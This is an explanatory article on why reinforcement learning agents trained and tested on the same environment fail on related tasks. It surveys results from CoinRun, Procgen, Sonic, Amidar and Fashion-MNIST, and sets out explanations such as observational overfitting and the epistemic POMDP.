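# Why reinforcement learning agents fail on tasks related to the one they were trained on, and how evaluation can hide it

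## What does it mean to test a reinforcement learning agent on the task it was trained on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers use it to train programs that play games and control robots, and to make language models better at solving problems. The learning program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. To find out how good an agent has become, researchers have mostly run it again in the environment where it learned and reported the score. We can call this practice train-test identity. The score measures how well the agent does in that one environment, but not whether it has learned a skill that would still work if, for example, a maze had a different exit or a robot carried a heavier load.

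### Policies, episodes and returns

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. For a robot arm that moves objects, the state might be the latest joint angles and velocities, the actions might be motor voltages, and the reward might be +1 for each object the arm picks up and places. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes.

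Many tasks break naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. After each episode the environment resets to a starting state, which is either always the same or a random draw from a fixed distribution. The return is the total reward in one episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

Here T is the last step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. In a maze whose only reward is 1 at the exit, with γ = 0.99, the return is 0.87 for an escape in 15 steps and 0.14 for an escape in 200 steps.

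A Markov decision process describes all this mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The standard problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return in a given process. It doesn't include a second process for testing.

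### Training contexts, test contexts and the gap between them

Generalisation needs a family of related tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a family as a contextual Markov decision process. At the start of each episode the environment draws a context, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The context might be the number from which a program generates a game level, or the friction of a floor. In medicine it could be the patient, since people respond differently to the same treatment. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) writes the state as a pair (c, s′), where c is the context and s′ is the part that changes from step to step. The context can affect the starting state, the transitions, the rewards and what the agent observes, but not the set of available actions.

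An experimenter now chooses a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, is a typical case: the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and then tests it on the full distribution of levels, with no further training. Performance under that last condition is zero-shot generalisation. If R(π, C) stands for the expected return of policy π over the contexts in C, the generalisation gap is

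GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

When the training and test contexts are identical, training return and test return are the same quantity, so the gap between them is zero for every policy, as Kirk and colleagues point out in a footnote. Suppose a share q of the test episodes uses training contexts, where the policy earns R_seen on average, and the rest use new contexts, where it earns R_new. The test return is then qR_seen + (1 − q)R_new, and the gap is (1 − q)(R_seen − R_new). At q = 1, R_new drops out of both expressions and the gap is zero however well or badly the policy would do in new contexts, so the experiment does not measure generalisation.

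A small gap is weak evidence even when the sets differ. A policy that acts at random will usually have a gap near zero because it does equally badly everywhere, and an easy test set can hide a weakness. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the test return first and using the gap as a supplement.

### A grid world with one goal

For example, an agent might start in the bottom-left corner of a ten-by-ten grid. At each step, it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. One cell is the goal, and the agent can observe its position. Entering the goal earns an undiscounted reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the agent doesn't reach the goal within twenty steps, the episode ends with no reward. During training, the goal is always five cells to the right of the start and three cells up.

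One policy that solves this task is "five right, three up, then stay". Another compares the agent's position with the goal's and moves to reduce the difference. Both score 1.0 in training and in any test that keeps the goal in place. If the goal is moved one cell to the right, the policy that compares positions still scores 1.0, but the memorised one stops next to the goal and scores 0, a gap of 1.0.

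The result depends on the choice of test goal, though. If the goal had moved one cell down instead, the memorised route would have crossed it on the way up and scored 1.0 again. Of the 99 possible goal cells, the route succeeds only on the eight it passes through, so its average return is 0.08 and the gap is 0.92. A single altered task can by chance make a policy look better or worse than it is, which is a reason to test on many.

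Researchers have built something close to the memorised policy for Atari games. The original Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the software through which agents play its games, used to start each game in the same state every time, so the same sequence of actions always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm named the Brute that exploits this. It stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried and follows the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The Brute also outscored DQN on Space Invaders but scored lower on the other three games in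 the comparison. Earlier work, using a different protocol, had found that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then repeated the experiment, including training, with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The Brute's score on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. This random repetition, now known as sticky actions, removes the advantage of memorising a sequence of actions, but the agent is still tested on the game it trained on. DQN's steady score is therefore evidence that it responds to what is on the screen, but it doesn't show how well DQN would play a version of Asterix with different rules or graphics.

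### How a related task can differ

"Related" covers several kinds of change, and an agent that copes with one may fail on another.

| Difference | What changes in the decision process | In the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The starting state, including walls and objects | A wall crosses the usual route |
| Appearance | What the agent observes, while the underlying state stays the same | The goal cell is blue instead of green |
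| Dynamics | The transition function | The floor is slippery, and some moves carry the agent two cells |
| Goal | The reward function | The goal is one cell further right |
| Horizon | The number of steps that success requires | The grid is larger and the goal is sixty cells away |
| Whole environment | Potentially everything, including the actions | The agent has to buy a shirt in an online shop |

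The first four rows correspond roughly to the kinds of variation in the survey by Kirk and colleagues. Researchers have studied some kinds more than others: of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary the observations, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. The survey's explanation is that rearranging objects or recolouring a simulator is easier than building one with adjustable physics, and that changing the reward also requires some way to tell the agent what it should now do. The categories can also overlap, since moving a visible goal changes both what the agent sees and the reward.

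Some of these changes look minor to a person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) trained agents only on the original versions of 17 Atari games and tested them with one to four modifications per game. Other changes are much larger. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares how language-model agents perform in the environment where they trained and in different ones, such as a shopping website and a text-based crafting world. A contextual Markov decision process with one fixed set of actions fits that case poorly, unless writing text counts as the shared action.

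Test contexts are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training contexts, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one, as when a robot trained in simulation is used in a real building. An agent can still perform much worse in testing than in training when the source is the same. According to *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the return on a limited number of training environments typically produces an overfitted policy, even when those environments come from the test distribution.

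The other distinction is whether the agent could have reached the test situation during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 40 starting situations in a small world of four connected rooms and tested them on 40 new ones. They used two test sets, both made up of "unseen" tasks. In one, they changed only the agent's position and direction. An agent that explored enough in training could have reached those states, and a policy that is optimal from every reachable state must succeed on them. In the other, they also changed the doorways to an arrangement absent from training. The agent could not have reached these states however much it explored, so success depends on the policy treating new states like similar old ones.

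### Why researchers test on the training task

Much of reinforcement learning developed as the study of how to optimise behaviour in a fixed problem. If the aim is the highest return in one Markov decision process, the return in that process is the right thing to measure. In this tradition, "generalisation" meant acting well in new states of the same process. According to *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), empirical studies up to then had mostly trained and tested each agent in the same fixed environment.

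There was also an argument that the usual worry about overfitting did not apply to reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the model can fit the accidents of a fixed data set, so researchers hold back some of the data to detect this. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues observed that a reinforcement learning researcher usually has a simulator and can generate fresh data for every evaluation. Fresh data deals well with accidents of sampling within one environment. It helps less when the simulator is deterministic, as the Brute shows, because a new episode may exactly repeat an old one.

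The best argument for testing an agent on the task it was trained on is that studies of online reinforcement learning, where the agent learns while it acts, evaluate the learning algorithm rather than any policy it produces. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an experiment to placing rats in a maze. The psychologist has no interest in maze-running itself and uses the maze to study how rats learn. Each run of an online study begins with an untrained agent, and the result is the reward it collects as it learns. There is no separate training phase, so a test set cannot be held out from it.

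The original Atari protocol used separate games for tuning and evaluating learning methods, but it trained and tested each agent on the same game. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) tuned its methods on five games and evaluated them on 50 others. In each game, an agent played 5,000 training episodes and then 500 evaluation episodes with learning switched off. This design tests whether a learning method works on games it wasn't tuned for, but not whether any of the resulting policies can play a different game.

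Sometimes the training task is the only one that matters. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a language model on a single research problem, with 50 training steps of 512 attempts each, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. For a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets of numbers, the method lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The goal is a better bound, which others can check directly. The policy is only a means of finding it, so its performance on other problems is irrelevant here. It may even do badly on average, as long as one attempt beats the record.

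Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which is specialising in the tasks one cares about at the expense of all others, from overfitting, which is specialising in the evaluation at the expense of the tasks one cares about. By this definition, "five right, three up" is a good controller for a warehouse cart whose destination never moves, but a bad one if the destination changes. They add that if only one environment matters, planning methods could replace learning. This seems to overlook games and search problems that are too large to plan exactly. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that many groups use reinforcement learning to solve simulated problems of this kind, and they accept this on the condition that the effort spent on tuning counts towards the total effort the algorithm requires.

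Testing an agent on its training task is no longer legitimate when the conclusion reaches beyond that task. The rat-in-a-maze defence, for instance, covers agents that keep learning in use. Many deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policies are neural networks, cannot do this because they need too much experience or would be unsafe while they learned. Engineers train them in simulation and then deploy the finished policy, so the supervised learning rule of testing on separate data applies. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which introduced the test game CoinRun, likens scoring agents on their training environments to testing on the training set. Claims about understanding also need a different test. For Atari, testing and deployment are "effectively the same", as *ToyBox* (2018) puts it, and showing that an agent reasons or generalises takes more than another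 run of the same game.

Even a claim about the learning algorithm alone may be wrong if it is based on tests in one environment. Whiteson and colleagues give the example of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A program with the optimal policy built in would beat every program that has to learn. Designers can give a program a milder form of the same advantage through their choice of learning rate or state representation. Whiteson and colleagues call it environment overfitting when a learning algorithm fits its test environment so closely that it does poorly in others where it should work.

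Kirk and colleagues propose that all reinforcement learning research, not only work on generalisation, should hold some contexts back from training and test agents on those. The current default, testing on the training contexts, would become a special case. They concede that when an agent trains on nearly the whole range of contexts, testing on the rest rules out little more than memorisation. Testing only on the training contexts leaves memorisation possible as well.

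## How much does performance fall on levels the agent has not seen?

In 2018, several research groups began training agents on one set of game levels and testing them on another. Most used procedural generation, in which a program turns a number, called a seed, into an arrangement of walls, enemies and rewards, so new levels never run out. The rules and controls are the same in every level. On new levels, the agents' performance ranged from almost as good as in training to complete failure, depending largely on how many levels they had trained on.

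### Mazes with ten to ten thousand training levels

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues built grid mazes in which an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on mazes that the same generator made from different seeds. A perfect episode earned 2.1 in every maze, while an untrained agent usually ran out of time and scored below zero.

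On the simplest type of maze, the best agents all earned the full 2.1 in training, however many mazes they trained on. In new mazes, they earned −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

The fairly small networks researchers use can memorise many mazes, even though agents meet so many different states in training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly keeping or reversing the sign of an object's reward in each training maze, and the choice stayed the same whenever that maze came up again. Agents couldn't tell an object's value from its appearance, so they could do well only by remembering individual mazes. They still earned 2.1 on 100 such mazes, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000, but scored below zero in test mazes. This shows that agents in the ordinary mazes could have been memorising, but doesn't prove that they were.

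### How CoinRun's gap shrinks

In OpenAI's CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past pits, saws and monsters to reach a coin, which is the only reward. OpenAI trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply. All learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, for a small network of the kind first used on Atari games and for a deeper one called IMPALA.

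| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
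| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network's training score is 33 points higher than its test score with 100 training levels, 23 points higher with 1,000, 12 with 4,000 and less than 2 with 16,000. About a third of that narrowing comes from the training score, which falls by 10 points as the network copes less well with a larger set. The training score of IMPALA, a deeper network, stays almost constant, and its test score rises to within 2 points of it by 4,000 levels. With only 100 training levels, though, IMPALA does no better on new levels than the small network.

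Many CoinRun levels are easy, so solving two thirds of new levels after seeing only 100 is less impressive than it sounds. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a later version of the game without letting it see the screen, and the agent still scored half the maximum.

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. OpenAI also tested IMPALA, with an added memory, in random mazes where the agent sees only the cells around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins per level, the training score fell from 14.0 points at 100 levels to 10.4 at 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. OpenAI attributes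 the rise to a natural curriculum in large sets, in which skills from some levels help with others.

OpenAI then fixed the number of CoinRun training levels at 500 and tried other ways to raise the test score. Several were forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. An L2 penalty keeps the network's weights small, dropout switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers. Data augmentation alters the training images, here by covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles. All four methods helped, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining the L2 penalty, batch normalisation and data augmentation gave only slightly better results than the best of them alone, which suggests that they address much the same weakness. A network larger than IMPALA also improved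 the score, but further increases in size brought diminishing returns.

These techniques were already standard in supervised learning but rare in deep reinforcement learning. OpenAI guesses that this is because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. If so, testing agents on their training levels made them look better than they were and also hid the value of methods that would have improved them.

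### Random starts and random actions

Before researchers had separate test levels, they used randomness to detect memorisation. Sticky actions had revealed memorisation in the Brute, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether randomness would also reveal overfitting in neural networks. They trained agents without it, then ran them on the training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Even agents that failed in new mazes still scored highly in the training mazes.

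Sticky actions and random starts take the agent to other places in a familiar maze, but they don't produce an unfamiliar one. They therefore detect a policy that ignores what it observes, but can miss one that responds to its observations in ways that work only on the training levels. For example, a policy could be a table listing the best move from every cell of ten mazes. If a sticky action pushes the agent one cell off its route, or the agent starts in a random cell, the table still has the right move, but it is useless in an eleventh maze.

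The evidence that randomness during training prevents overfitting is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, random starts and sticky actions improved test scores a little, but agents could still learn the coin-toss rewards almost perfectly. In CoinRun, OpenAI raised the test score more by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, or by rewarding it for keeping its choices varied, than by any form of regularisation. The comparison isn't entirely even, since these agents trained for 512 million steps and those with the L2 penalty for 256 million. OpenAI also expected the benefit to vary greatly between games and to be smaller in games that are already unpredictable. Randomness can be worth adding to training, but a test still needs levels the agent hasn't seen, as Zhang and colleagues recommend even for noisy environments.

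### Sonic and Procgen

Human designers made the levels for the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, so there are far fewer of them. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) splits 58 levels from three Sonic games into 47 for training and 11 for testing. An agent earns up to 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. It may practise on a test level for a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, before its final score there. The benchmark therefore measures how much earlier training speeds up learning on a new level, which is a more lenient test than zero-shot generalisation.

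A PPO agent trained on all 47 levels averaged 5,084 points on them at the end of training. After practicing on the test levels, it averaged 3,926 there, compared with 1,755 for PPO without earlier training. The official score averages over the whole practice period, and by that measure the pretrained agent scored 3,128. This was only 14% higher than the best score without earlier training, which was 2,749 by Rainbow, an improved form of DQN. Four people, who had two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level, averaged 7,438.

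Results varied widely between levels. The PPO agent scored 6,364 and 8,336 on the two training levels from the Star Light Zone, but averaged 1,445 during practice on the zone's third level. Levels in one zone tend to share graphics and objects but differ in layout. An agent with no earlier training averaged 2,134 on that third level, so the earlier training slowed learning here.

OpenAI also ran a public Sonic competition, in which 229 teams submitted solutions (*Retro Contest*, 2018). Skilled designers made 11 new levels for the final test. The winners scored 4,692 with an improved version of the pretrained PPO agent. The runners-up scored 4,446 with a well-tuned Rainbow agent that learned each test level from scratch. With so few training levels, pretraining on other levels helped only slightly more than careful tuning.

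Procgen followed in 2019 with 16 games, each with an endless supply of levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on each game for 200 million steps, using sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost all games, agents strongly overfitted the small sets, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on unseen levels as on training levels. Wider versions of the IMPALA network learned faster and generalised better, whereas the small Atari network learned almost nothing from such varied levels.

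In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues imitated how researchers had been using Atari. Each episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved on to the next in a fixed order whenever it succeeded. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training curves seemed to show real progress. When Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, they found that the same agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

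### Changed physics and altered game states

Levels can differ in their physics as well as their layout. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* varied the physics of six control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a simulated robot walk. Each task had a version with fixed physics, one that drew quantities such as mass and friction from a range around their usual values, and an extreme one with values outside that range. The study compared two plain algorithms, PPO and A2C, with two add-ons meant to improve generalisation. EPOpt trains mainly on the episodes that went worst, and RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can work out the current physics as it acts. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

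| Algorithm | Fixed physics in training and test | Varied physics in training and test | Test physics outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

The study's figures support a narrower claim than its main conclusion, which is that plain algorithms generalise better than methods built for the purpose. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2% of episodes even with fixed physics, so it had not learned the tasks, and its poor results elsewhere can't be used to judge how well it generalises. RL² also struggled to learn within the 15,000 training episodes. But EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO in all three columns. It did better on the three tasks where actions are continuous quantities, such as forces, and worse on the other three.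 These figures are for simple networks without memory, except for RL², which requires it. The more useful lesson may be that a plain algorithm trained with varied physics copes fairly well with similar variation in testing.

Averages also hide some steep drops in performance. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO succeeded in 86% of episodes with fixed physics, 40% with varied physics and 10% outside the training range. But the size of such drops depends on the ranges, which the researchers set by hand so that an agent trained on fixed physics would struggle in the varied version and fail in the extreme one.

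Newer work shows the same pattern. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, PPO improved steadily on the robot simulation it trained in, but its score stayed low when mass, friction or gravity changed. The paper's specialised method adjusts the reward based on how well the agent does in separate validation environments. It transferred better than PPO, although part of the advantage may come from the extra environments.

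In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) changed the agent's starting situation but not the rules. They used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of lines, avoids enemies and earns points for each line segment crossed for the first time. They wrote a copy of the game with an editable board, trained a DQN agent on the normal version and tested the agent in positions it could never have reached.

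Marking a single segment as already crossed cut the agent's reward to about a tenth in one example, even though this left less of the level to complete. Moving the player's starting point had a similar effect. In the worst cases the agent mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had crossed a single segment. Difficulty alone does not explain these drops, because agents trained in the altered games earned 77% of the normal reward with some segments already crossed and 90% with random starting points. Difficulty is harder to rule out when enemies were removed, since even an agent trained under that condition earned only 14%.

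Starting each training episode with fifty random actions nearly doubled the agent's reward in the altered positions. OpenAI saw a similar benefit from randomness in CoinRun, but in both cases it solved only part of the problem. Making the network smaller also helped somewhat, whereas in CoinRun and Procgen larger networks did better. This may be because extra capacity helps only when the training levels are varied enough for the agent to learn something general. The experiment shows that an agent can play a game well and still fail after a change that a human player would barely notice, but it covers only one game and one family of agents, so it can't show how common such fragility is.

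### Results from 2026

Researchers still use Procgen's 200-level protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses it in an easier setting that needs less computing. But a Procgen score doesn't always measure generalisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 fixed levels per game and scores them on the same 200, so its results show training performance. That suits its question about how agents estimate value when they train in many environments at once.

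*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares PPO agents with random play on eight Procgen games. After 8 million steps, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was almost the same in two of the games. In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, agents scored 7.5 on training levels and 5.9 on new ones. In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem, they scored 4.4 and 2.9. But random play scores 1.2 on new Miner levels and 3.2 on new Heist levels, so the Miner agents had learned a good deal that carried over, while the Heist agents did no better than chance.

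More training didn't help in Heist. After 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel, the agents solved about 69% of the training levels but only 30% of new ones, no better than the 32% for random play. Keshari points out that the agents in the study are weak by Procgen standards, particularly after 8 million steps, so the results don't represent the best current methods. But the original Heist curve from 2019 also ended close to chance.

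Keshari found that test scores can also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. A PPO policy assigns a probability to each action, and the tester can either sample an action according to those probabilities or always take the likeliest one. The same Miner agents scored 5.9 on new levels when their actions were sampled and 0.6 when they always took the likeliest action, which is worse than random play. Of eleven published Procgen programs that test on new levels, nine leave this choice to a default setting. A reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

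More levels still help, as they did in CoinRun. *Stack more levels* (2026) trained PPO agents to play Super Mario on between 100 and 50,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. An agent rewarded for running won 9% of the new levels after training on 100 levels and 65% after training on 50,000. One rewarded for collecting coins rose from 20% to 86%. The agent rewarded for killing enemies rose from 22% to 82% at 10,000 levels but dropped to 68% at 50,000. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so with 50,000 levels they saw each one less often. The study suggests that fighting may take more practice than running or collecting.

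*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tests a change of rules separately from every other kind of change. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each either 0 or 1, and flips one cell per step. A hidden rule then updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The agent's goal is to turn the whole row to 0 within 32 steps. Pan kept 30 of the 256 possible rules for testing.

Seven types of agent succeeded in 6% to 8% of episodes on the training rules and 4% to 6% on the held-out rules. Success fell by 30% to 42% relative to the training score, consistently over 20 repetitions. This is weak evidence about generalisation, because agents that fail in more than 90% of episodes on the training rules have little skill to transfer. Some of their successes may require no skill. Rule 0, for example, sets every cell to 0 whatever the agent does. The held-out rules may also be harder, since 22 of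 the 30 produce chaotic behaviour. Even a planning program that knew the current rule succeeded in only 19% of episodes, though it had a limited search budget.

The benchmark's second measure doesn't settle the matter either. Pan reports the row's distance from the goal at the end of each episode, as the proportion of wrong cells. For every type of agent, this figure is exactly one minus the success rate, or about 0.93 on the training rules. A random row would have a distance of about 0.5, so the reported figure is probably not the distance.

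## Why does success in training not carry over?

Policies that score equally well in training can perform very differently on a related task, as in the grid world with one goal. Research points to three causes. An agent may respond to features that predict reward only in its training levels. Its experience may be too limited to determine what a new level requires, and its policy may not account for that uncertainty. Or several goals may fit the training reward equally well, and the agent may learn one that its designers did not intend.

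### Features that predict reward only in training

In a side-scrolling game, the background moves left as the character runs right, so the position of a cloud roughly indicates the character's progress. The timer does too, if the agent plays a level the same way each time. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues looked for such cues in the Sonic benchmark. They trained agents on its training levels to a score of 5,000 points and drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the agent's choices. The maps highlighted the scoreboard, timer, clouds and background textures.

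Saliency maps give only a hint of what a policy uses, so the researchers also changed the image. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still learned to earn 5,000 points on the training levels. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the small Atari network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs (40), but small compared with the remaining gap between training and test scores. The scoreboard therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap, though the comparison is rough because test episodes started from various points within a level.

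Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting: the agent overfits to properties of its observations that have no bearing on how the game works. To isolate it, they kept the underlying decision process fixed and varied only what the agent observes:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the underlying state, such as the positions of the character and the monsters, and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that mean the same in every level, g_θ produces features that depend on the level, and h combines the two into one observation. A policy that uses only the features from f does equally well in every level.

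A one-dimensional example shows why training may not find that policy. Suppose the best action is k times the state s, and the agent observes two numbers. The first, x, always equals s. The second, y, equals s in some levels and −s in others. If the only training level has y = s, then every policy of the form

a = αkx + (1 − α)ky

is perfect there, whatever the value of α. In a new level with y = −s, the same policy produces the action (2α − 1)ks, which is right only if α = 1. With α = ½, the agent does nothing at all. Song and colleagues studied this problem with 100 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant dimensions. For a version that lasts a single step, they proved that ordinary training from a random starting point always leaves some weight on the irrelevant part, so there must be a gap. In their experiments with longer episodes, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant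 dimensions.

The choice of network also affects how well an agent generalises. In one test, the agents saw only the level-specific features, so they could succeed only by memorising levels. The small Atari network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise even two. On new CoinRun levels the ranking is reversed, with the larger IMPALA doing best and the Atari network worst. Song and colleagues suggest that the structure of the larger networks biases training towards simpler policies, which would help to explain why they often generalise better despite having more capacity to memorise.

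In their setup, the irrelevant features always occupy the same place in the observation, so penalizing the weights applied to them would solve the problem. A real game is harder in this respect because such features move around the screen. The explanation also covers only cases where a policy that ignored the misleading features would succeed. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, give an example where removing such features isn't enough. They hid the walls and the goal in Procgen's Maze, which left almost nothing in the image to overfit to. An agent with memory still solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, presumably by bumping into walls until its path revealed which maze it was in. In new mazes, it did about as well as random play.

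### How a visible task can behave as if it were partly hidden

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* explains how an agent can fail in new settings even when none of the features it relies on are misleading. Its example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in any zoo. The robot can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows unambiguously where the otters are. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read all of their maps perfectly. Reading the map then earns a higher return than peeking, so ordinary training favours it. But if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking is the better strategy in new zoos, even though it is worse in every training zoo.

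Nothing in the new zoo is hidden, since the map contains the answer. But the robot doesn't know how to read that particular map, and this has the same effect as hiding the otters. The paper describes the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state, like a card player who can't see the other hands. It calls this one the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is something the agent lacks the knowledge to work out. The construction has four steps:

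1. A prior, P(M), assigns a probability to every decision process M that the agent might face.
2. Training provides evidence D about how the training contexts behave. Combining it with the prior gives a posterior, P(M | D). Processes that are likely under the posterior fit the training contexts but can still differ in new ones.
3. Each episode begins with a random draw of one process from the posterior, which stays fixed until the episode ends.
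4. The agent observes the current state of that process, but not which process it is.

The central proposition states that, if the true process is itself a draw from the prior, the expected test return of a policy π equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP:

J_POMDP(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in process M. The proposition follows in a few lines because both sides average over the same posterior. It lets us apply established results about POMDPs to generalisation. A fully observed process always has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, but in a POMDP the optimal policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may need to act randomly. An agent can therefore learn an optimal policy for its training contexts that lacks the memory or randomness it needs in new ones.

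### An agent that repeats its wrong guess

The paper tests this with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent guesses a picture's category. If it is wrong, it loses 1 point and has to guess again on the same picture, up to 20 times. The episode ends early if it guesses correctly. The researchers trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on others. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended.

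The researchers compared DQN with two alternatives. One followed DQN's first guess and, if that was wrong, guessed at random from then on. The other used a separately trained classifier and tried the categories in order, from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but both alternatives did better than DQN on new ones. Poor exploration can't be the reason for this failure, because the researchers had given DQN the result of every possible guess on every training picture.

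To see the size of the effect, suppose a smaller version of the task has three labels, and the training evidence gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a new picture. The agent has at most ten guesses and loses one point for each wrong one. An agent that repeats its top guess loses nothing with probability 0.6 and ten points with probability 0.4, for an average loss of 4. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely, ruling out each wrong one, loses 0, 1 or 2 points, for an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. On training pictures, both agents lose nothing because they know the label.

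| Strategy | Needs memory of earlier guesses | Cost on a training picture | Average cost on the new picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the likeliest label | No | 0 | 4.0 |
| Draw each guess at random, with fixed probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 | No | 0 | 1.6 |
| Try the likeliest label, then guess uniformly at random | Yes | 0 | 1.2 |
| Eliminate labels in order of probability | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |

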